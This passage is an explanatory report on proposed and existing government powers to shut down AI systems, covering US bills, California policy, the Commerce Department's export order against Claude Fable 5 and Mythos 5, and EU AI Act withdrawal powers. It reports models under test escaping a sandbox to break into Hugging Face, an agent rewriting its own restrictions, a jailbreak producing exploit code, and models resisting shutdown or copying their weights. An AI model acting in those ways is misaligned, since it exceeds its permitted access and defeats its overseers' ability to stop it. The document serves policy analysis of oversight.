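# Government power to shut down AI systems, and the exemption for testing

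## What a government shutdown power is, and how it reached legislatures

A government shutdown power over artificial intelligence (AI) is the legal authority of an official or a court to make a company slow, restrict or switch off an AI system it runs. Newspapers and politicians usually call it a "kill switch". In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic, members of the US Congress and experts advising the governor of California all proposed versions of it. Most came after AI systems under test at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. None of the proposals had become law by early December 2026.

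The proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which laws usually identify by the computing power or money used to train them. Training produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Running a model to produce answers or actions is called inference. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using other software, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment with no intended route to the outside, which should contain the effects of anything a model does there. Some of this testing is red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack or provoke a system to find its weaknesses and dangerous behaviour.

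### Off switch, duty and order

The phrase "kill switch" is used for a company's own off switch, a legal duty to maintain one, and a government's power to order a shutdown. The off switch lets the company's staff block a customer, withdraw a model or stop all inference. AI companies already have internal safeguards and access controls of this kind, as Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) pointed out, and they use them when they see fit. The legal duty requires the company to have a working switch but lets it decide when to use it. A government's power to order a shutdown moves that decision from the company to an official or a judge.

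Suppose a company notices on a Friday evening that an agent it rents to customers has begun to rewrite the restrictions on its own behaviour. If the only safeguard is the company's own off switch, the company decides whether the danger justifies an interruption, and it may leave the agent running over the weekend. If the law requires the company to maintain the switch, a regulator could fine it for a broken one, but the agent could still run until Monday. Someone outside the company could stop the agent on Saturday only if they had the power to order a shutdown.

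The most fully drafted proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, contains both the duty and the power, in separate subsections. A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for neglecting the duty and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency-order subsection. The company would keep the switch and carry out the order itself, and the Department of Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explained. An order would therefore fully shut down a model only if the company's engineers could stop every running copy.

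### California's first attempt

California's legislature took up the duty two years before Congress did. State senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required the largest developers to build a kill switch and submit to outside safety audits, and would have made their liability for harm clearer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Both houses passed it despite fierce industry opposition. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, calling it "well-intentioned" but not the best way to protect the public, according to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'*.

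Newsom's veto left California without a kill-switch requirement, and the compromise that followed did not add one. He convened a group of researchers whose June 2025 report contributed to Senate Bill 53, which he signed that year and which took effect in 2026. The law requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk and to report critical safety incidents to the state. CalMatters described it as transparency in place of regulatory control. Developers must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. An AI system's break-in to a company's servers may not have to be reported if nobody is injured, which is one reason the law came back to the governor in 2026.

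### The federal bill and its supporters

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat from Los Angeles County, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the Department of Homeland Security, through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to write rules for the shutdown duty within 90 days of enactment. It would also let the department's secretary issue an emergency order, a binding instruction to stop or restrict a particular system, after finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Companies would have to report such incidents. The bill applies only to large commercial developers, meaning companies that sell access to a system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop and that earned them at least $500 million in the previous year.

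Five advocacy groups endorsed the bill when it was introduced. Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), clearly names four of them: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI. It garbles the fifth name, which PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* gives as the Future of Life Institute. The announcement lists no AI developers among the endorsers.

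The groups support the bill for different reasons. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network argued that developers able to stop their agents will ship faster and win customers in riskier markets. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute cited national security, mainly the threat of AI-run cyberattacks and AI help with chemical and biological weapons. Connor Leahy of ControlAI welcomed the bill as a first step but said it does not resolve the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office reported it, that figure concerns the duty to keep a switch, so it is weak evidence of whether voters want the Department of Homeland Security to decide when a company must use it.

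Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Reason in *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly enough against a real intrusion, and more likely to use it wrongly. That is an argument against the government's power to order a shutdown. He also worried that companies would meet the official standard and stop there, "as opposed to competing on safety". This applies to the duty to have a working shutdown mechanism as well, since a company may well treat a legal minimum as a target. But Thierer accepted that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, and requiring them to be able to do so is a fairly modest minimum to start from.

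The bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and news coverage up to early December reports no vote or other step since. Lieu said on 9 November that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the arrival of the new members. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse.

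A reintroduced bill would have better-placed supporters. On 18 November, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, the party's fourth-ranking post in the chamber. The November elections gave the party majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Donald Trump is the obvious obstacle. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry and has encouraged companies to police themselves.

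### The proposals of autumn 2026

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch on 18 September 2026, two years after the veto. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to report on possible changes to California's AI laws. One of these was a required kill switch for frontier models, with an independent body continually checking that it works. The order itself placed no requirement on developers, and it did not cover whether officials should be able to order the switch's use.

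In the same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. The bill goes well beyond an emergency power. It would outlaw AI that exceeds human intelligence and systems that show listed warning traits, and it would pause the development of advanced AI in general. It has not become law.

In October, Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend a model that posed an imminent threat of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in damage. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, no other department or officer could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use. That clause would be hard to reconcile with H.R. 9917, which gives the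 Secretary of Homeland Security such a power. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, summarising the original report in Politico, added that the draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The coverage at that point identified no member of Congress who had backed the draft.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is a House bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models as part of a wider scheme of oversight. Neither proposal has become law, and Obernolte and Trahan have been revising theirs. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary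 of a version that would leave stricter state laws in place, but the legislative text had not appeared a week later.

California's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, the governor's deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. It went beyond the question in the executive order. Developers would have to show that they can shut their models down, and the state would gain authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* described the state's power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong.

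The recommendations are not binding, and California currently has no such power, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* noted. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. Newsom is about to leave office, so the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, would probably decide whether to sign one.

The last and least developed of the year's proposals is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of it on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs also promised "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that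 pose a serious and immediate danger. There is no bill yet, and Beyer said the three were still taking advice on the text.

### A bill about an escape that leaves out tests

H.R. 9917 reached the House two days after OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left their sandbox and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In announcing the bill, Lieu and Moran named the break-in as one of two recent incidents whose problems it addresses. The other was in June, when the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models.

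Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quoted OpenAI as saying that the break-in happened during an internal evaluation of the models' hacking ability. The bill's definition of a covered incident includes only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". On a plain reading, this may exclude an escape that begins during a test, in which case the company would have no duty under the bill to report it and the secretary would have no power to issue an order.

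The dates show that the sponsors did not write the bill in response to the break-in. The draft on Lieu's website, which already contained the exclusion for testing, is stamped 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause on 21 July, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review. Such an exclusion also has an ordinary purpose, since red-teamers try to provoke bad behaviour and a law that treated each success as an emergency would punish them for looking. But the sponsors kept the exclusion when they later presented the bill as an answer to the Hugging Face break-in. Unless the words "structured testing" stop applying once a model gets out of the test, the bill does not cover the incident its sponsors cite as the reason to pass it.

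## Halting AI under laws that already exist

The Commerce Department's June action against Anthropic, which Lieu and Moran cited, shows that a US official can already take an AI model out of use without a kill-switch law. Anthropic switched off two new models for all customers worldwide within hours, and most customers waited nearly three weeks to regain access. But export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad, mainly cover goods, software and technical know-how, and are poorly suited to a running AI model.

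### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to a Bloomberg report carried in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

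The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Americans could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explained that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic's older models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned business customers to look for the models inside their sales and coding tools, since some of these tools may switch automatically to the newest version.

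Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He gave no facts to support this. The actual cause seems to have been a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, or a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. They used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

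The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the order, sets out both accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyberweapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and repair its flaws. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

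If those tests are right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result, but its claim is specific, and the government has published no evidence against it.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, defended the order before a House committee in July (S&P Global, 2026). Members asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler would not confirm it, and said the order came from the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation makes such assessments. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That makes the order harder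 to explain, though strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

In March, the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought limits on military use of its models and contract talks broke down (Fortune, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. These facts don't prove that the order was a punishment. But because Lutnick had given no standard for judging a model, Anthropic could not easily show that he had treated it differently from its competitors.

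### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The department can issue these letters quickly because it does not have to publish a draft rule or wait for comments. Kessler told the House committee that the letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

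Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identified two legal grounds in the letter. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in listed countries. The firm thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using a rule about particular countries to demand a licence for every foreign person.

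A more basic difficulty is that using a model may not be an export. When a customer in Toronto asks a question and gets an answer, the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if the underlying technology or source code was not transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The House would probably not have needed the bill if the department already had that power.

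Lutnick's order also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued that a user who receives an answer has not received the model's technology. It cited a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to technology alone is not a release.

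Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of this. If the answers can carry much of a model's ability abroad, giving access looks more like transferring the technology. Harvard Law Review countered that the deemed-export rule leaves out ordinary finished software, even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, work backwards from it to the source code.

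Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the department and called its legal authority plausible, though he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might count as controlled technology. But that argument justifies controlling only the dangerous answers. To ban all foreign use, the department would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, which was the point in dispute.

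The rules fit the model weights much better, since the weights are the technology itself. A control on the weights alone would not have affected customers. It would have applied mainly to Anthropic's foreign engineers, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw.

The sceptics have the stronger case on access, because the department's own published advice supports them, but no court has decided the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane.

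BIS has since claimed more authority over remote computing, though for chips rather than models. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was outside its rules, and that the Remote Access Security Act had still not become law. The rule also creates a new kind of "is informed" letter for specified items. It suggests that the department is unlikely to wait for Congress, but it does not settle whether a conversation with a model is an export.

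Even on the department's reading, export law would not help with many of the dangers that H.R. 9917 is meant to address. Suppose an agent escapes its sandbox at a California company and starts attacking a hospital in Ohio. If only Americans are running the agent, the company may not be exporting anything, in which case a licence requirement would not oblige the company to stop the agent.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment that officials can track by serial number. The June order still took effect because Anthropic ran the model itself and could cut off access centrally. The objection is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download.

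### How the controls ended

Four members of the House, including Lieu and Obernolte, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). They asked what technical evidence the department had, whether other models could do the same things, and whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked what would persuade the department to lift the restriction and who would decide. A statute would normally settle roughly these questions in advance.

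Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence, and let the company's foreign employees use the model again. He wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed off even though it had more safeguards, presumably because the government could vet a short list of users but not the general public.

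The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, according to Anthropic, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models", according to Lutnick's letter, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. An order prompted by one jailbreak had led to commitments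 covering models that Anthropic had not yet released. The company may well have been willing to make these commitments anyway, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it negotiated them while its main product was switched off.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported a government power to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, a few days before the letter arrived. In October the company circulated a draft bill, consistent with that position, that would send the decision to a federal judge.

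### Voluntary review and OpenAI's restricted launch

Ten days before Lutnick's letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing models before release. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to choose those partners.

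Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models. Lutnick's demand for a licence probably did not legally contradict this, because the clause limits what officials can do under that section and does not remove powers they have under other laws. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) observed that the clause does not address export controls, and that a model designated for its hacking ability would be a strong candidate for them.

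At the administration's request, OpenAI voluntarily limited the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners on 26 June, the day Lutnick relaxed the order against Anthropic. The company called this a short-term step towards wider release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

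No published order compelled OpenAI to do this, but complying with a request from an official who can restrict a company's models is only partly voluntary. Anthropic's models had by then been subject to export controls for two weeks, and any competitor could see what might happen to a company that refused. When Kessler was asked in July whether the government could make the next developer come forward, he answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

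The terms of the review are also secret. Officials went through a draft of the framework with several large technology companies on 4 August, and *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The White House finalised the framework that month but had not published it by 10 September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Outside developers and the public therefore could not tell what result would lead officials to ask for a delay.

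The administration's later steps added no power to halt a model. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), but it has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to appoint internal teams and outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

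The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation into several AI companies. Executive Order 14409 told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Both mainly deal with misconduct after it has happened, so they are of little use to an official who wants to stop a system immediately.

### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

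The European Union's AI Act contains express powers to take AI off the market, with separate procedures for models and for the products built on them. Article 93 covers general-purpose models, a category that includes frontier models. It lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores it up to 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

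The Commission would normally take other steps before a withdrawal. Its AI Office can demand documents from the provider. It can then evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing an alert. The office may then open talks with the provider, and the Commission can make any promises the provider offers binding instead of going further. Providers have a right to be heard and normally get at least ten working days to respond, but the Commission can act first in an urgent case.

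Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal and recall, the most drastic measure, does not repeat that condition. The only test that clearly applies to it is that the step be "necessary and appropriate", though a court might well read the stricter condition into the clause.

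Under Article 79, national market surveillance authorities can act against AI systems, such as a recruitment tool or a chatbot. An authority with good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object. If nobody does, the other member states must take matching steps.

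Both articles began to apply on 2 August 2026, too late for the Fable 5 episode. The digital omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, sought to postpone the duties on high-risk systems into 2027 and 2028 but did not change the start date of Article 93. Postponing those duties weakens Article 79 in practice, because a national authority has fewer rules to judge a system against.

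The EU's powers also concern models on its market. A recall could end a model's use in the EU, but the company could still run it in California, and the Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market. These powers are better suited to withdrawing a dangerous product than to stopping an agent that is in the middle of breaking into computers.

### What a dedicated statute would add

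Neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell from the June order what would make a model unlawful to offer. Anthropic argued that treating a narrow jailbreak as enough would stop nearly all new frontier models, because no developer can make one completely resistant. A statute can state the trigger, meaning the facts that must exist before an official may act. H.R. 9917's trigger is a covered incident, which TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) summarised as a catastrophic one. The Fable 5 jailbreak had caused no known harm, so the bill might have given the government less power in June than Lutnick took for himself. A company can plan around a stated trigger, and a judge can check whether officials have met it, though supporters of a kill switch may see the reduced power as a defect.

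A statute could also offer measures short of a full shutdown. Lutnick wanted to keep foreigners from using two models, but he used only a licence requirement, which Anthropic could not apply user by user, so Americans lost access too. An official with a choice of measures could have ordered the company to block cybersecurity requests for two weeks while leaving Fable 5 available for everything else. This would have depended on the filters working, which the government doubted, but it was worth trying before a worldwide shutdown.

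A statute could also provide for appeal by giving the developer written reasons, a deadline for review and a judge with power to lift the order. Legion LegalTech's real complaint was that it had lost a product for no stated reason, but it had to argue about the meaning of "export", and the case ended before a judge could rule on either. Adding an appeal may mean that orders take effect more slowly. Lutnick's letter worked in one evening, whereas a hearing beforehand could take weeks. For that reason, H.R. 9917 would make an order binding first and leave the challenge until afterwards.

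A new statute would leave the old powers in place unless it barred their use. Anthropic's draft would bar other officials from halting a model. Under a law without such a clause, a commerce secretary who found the new procedure too slow, or could not prove that its trigger had been met, could try the "is informed" letter again.

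## What a shutdown order can require, and whose systems it reaches

H.R. 9917, a U.S. House bill, does not define "shut down". It lists four things a company must be able to do: stop inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the technology down. A model cannot answer anyone or take any action once inference stops, so shutting the technology down presumably means something more, perhaps halting the model's training or powering off the machines that hold it. A company ordered only to "shut down" would have to guess what was required, and could be fined for guessing wrong.

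### The acts a shutdown can cover

Suppose a company rents out a coding agent, and one customer is using it to break into water utilities. The company could suspend that customer's account without affecting other customers, but this fails if the customer opens another account. It could throttle the agent by limiting how many requests it accepts or how fast it works, which would slow an attack that needs thousands of attempts. It could disable a capability, such as the agent's access to the internet. If the problem began with last week's update, it could return all customers to the earlier version.

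Ending user access is more drastic, since every customer loses the agent, but the company's staff and internal automated systems can still run it. Stopping all inference ends internal use as well. The difference matters most when the agent is misbehaving inside the company's network, because locking out customers would not stop it.

Halting training is separate from ending customer access. A model in training has no customers, but it may still be taking actions, because in reinforcement learning a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. In August 2026 OpenAI paused this kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Customers could keep using the models they already had. An order that only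 ended customer access would have cut off those customers while letting the training continue.

All these measures leave the weights in storage, so the company can start the model again later. Deleting every copy of the weights would be irreversible. H.R. 9917 instead requires a company under an order to preserve the weights and the telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. Investigators would need both of them to work out what went wrong, and a company that won an appeal would need the weights to restore its service. But someone could still steal the preserved weights, and the bill sets no security standard for storing them.

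### Deployment corrections

The relevant section of H.R. 9917 is titled "Shutdown-capability standard and graduated deployment-corrections framework". The phrase "deployment corrections" comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The paper uses it for the steps a developer can take when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous, or becomes dangerous because users have found ways to make it more capable. It borrows the approach from cybersecurity, where companies plan their response to a break-in before one happens.

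The paper sorts the steps a developer can take into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, restricting its capabilities or features, forbidding certain uses, and shutting it down. In the paper, shutdown can mean taking the model off the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying it, or barring its return until an independent reviewer approves.

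A developer does not have to work through these groups in order. O'Brien and colleagues described a toolbox from which companies could combine measures, and a later paper from the same institute, *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), placed the measures on a spectrum. For example, a company might let outside auditors keep full use of a model while filtering the answers everyone else receives. The 2024 paper added that the measures depend on continuous monitoring and on thresholds for when to use them, since a company cannot restrict a dangerous use it has not noticed.

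Two invented cases in the 2023 paper show how the choice might work. In one, a company raises the number of prompts that customers can send each hour. This lets agents built on its model run for much longer, and some are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers with safety-critical work, such as emergency services. It lifts the limit some months later, after identifying the people responsible.

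In the other case, somebody leaks the weights of one company's model, and users of the leaked model develop ways to get past the filters on a rival's more capable model. The more capable model then gives out dangerous information, including a process for developing airborne rabies. Its developer considers keeping access open for approved customers but decides that attackers could hack into their accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone, both because the danger is grave and because it has no narrower measure it can rely on.

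H.R. 9917 adapts this scheme only in part. When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security must *consider* requiring companies to have graduated measures to use when there is evidence of a credible risk of a covered incident. These include throttling, disabling a capability, suspending the system, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. But the final rules could omit them and require only the four basic abilities.

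The Secretary may order any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, and the wording seems broad enough to include throttling. But a company that had never built a way to throttle its model, or to disable one capability, might be unable to comply in an emergency. Anthropic had this problem in June, when it could not block foreign users without also blocking others. The Secretary would do better to require companies to build these tools in advance, so that they can carry out a proportionate order.

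### California's two approaches

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed SB 1047, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of that model and all its derivatives, so far as the developer controlled them. Derivatives included unmodified copies, lightly retrained versions and copies combined with other software. Before it began training a covered model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown. It would also have had to describe in writing, in detail, when it would do so.

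A strength of the definition is that a developer could not comply by closing its public website while it kept training the model or using it internally. But SB 1047 did not define lesser measures, such as suspending accounts or throttling the service. A developer could still have taken these steps, but the shutdown duty did not require it to have the capability.

California's report of November 2026 recommends that developers prepare a "Risk Containment Protocol" covering computing power, agents, access inside the company and deployment to customers. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, describes protocols that companies would draw up with their cloud providers, including measures to stop training, disable autonomous agents and restrict access to systems. The podcast host Rob Wiblin says in *California has a solid plan to stop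 rogue AI* that independent evaluators would check the plans, and that companies would have to red-team the ways a shutdown could fail, such as a model resisting it or copying its weights elsewhere.

According to UA.News, officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger has passed. H.R. 9917 has no equivalent rule on when an order ends, so an order under it could apparently last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside.

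| Measure | SB 1047 (2024) | H.R. 9917 (2026) | California report (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the model running | Required, for copies the developer controls | Required | Recommended, as a last resort |
| Suspend one account | Not in the shutdown duty | Required, including users the Secretary identifies | Recommended in general terms, as restricted access |
| Throttle or disable a capability | Not in the shutdown duty | The Secretary must consider requiring it | Possible as a less restrictive measure |
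| Halt training | Required | Not mentioned | Recommended |
| End internal use | Required | Implied by stopping inference | Recommended |

The California report has the best design of the three because it covers training and internal use and still recommends the smallest measure that works. It is also the least finished, because legislators would have to turn its recommendations into definitions a court could apply. Congress could add SB 1047's wording on training to H.R. 9917 in a single line.

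### Users the Secretary identifies

H.R. 9917's clause on suspending accounts covers much more than emergencies. A company must be able to suspend any account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of a covered incident, a violation of law, or a breach of the company's own terms of service.

Terms of service can forbid lawful behaviour. If a company banned the use of its model for election advertising, for example, the Secretary could identify a campaign volunteer as a risk. A "use pattern" could include far more people. If the pattern were asking a model to look for weaknesses in computer networks, it would include both criminals and the security staff who defend hospitals and banks.

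The clause requires a company to be able to suspend users, though the bill does not oblige it to do so whenever the Secretary names someone. A binding order requires a covered incident and must be proportionate to it, so a minor breach of the terms of service would rarely justify one. But a company might find it hard to refuse an informal request from the department that regulates it. A suspended user could not appeal under the bill, which gives that right only to the company. Limiting the clause to people who pose a risk of a covered incident would remove most of this danger while taking away little that the government needs in an emergency.

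### Which organisations the bill covers

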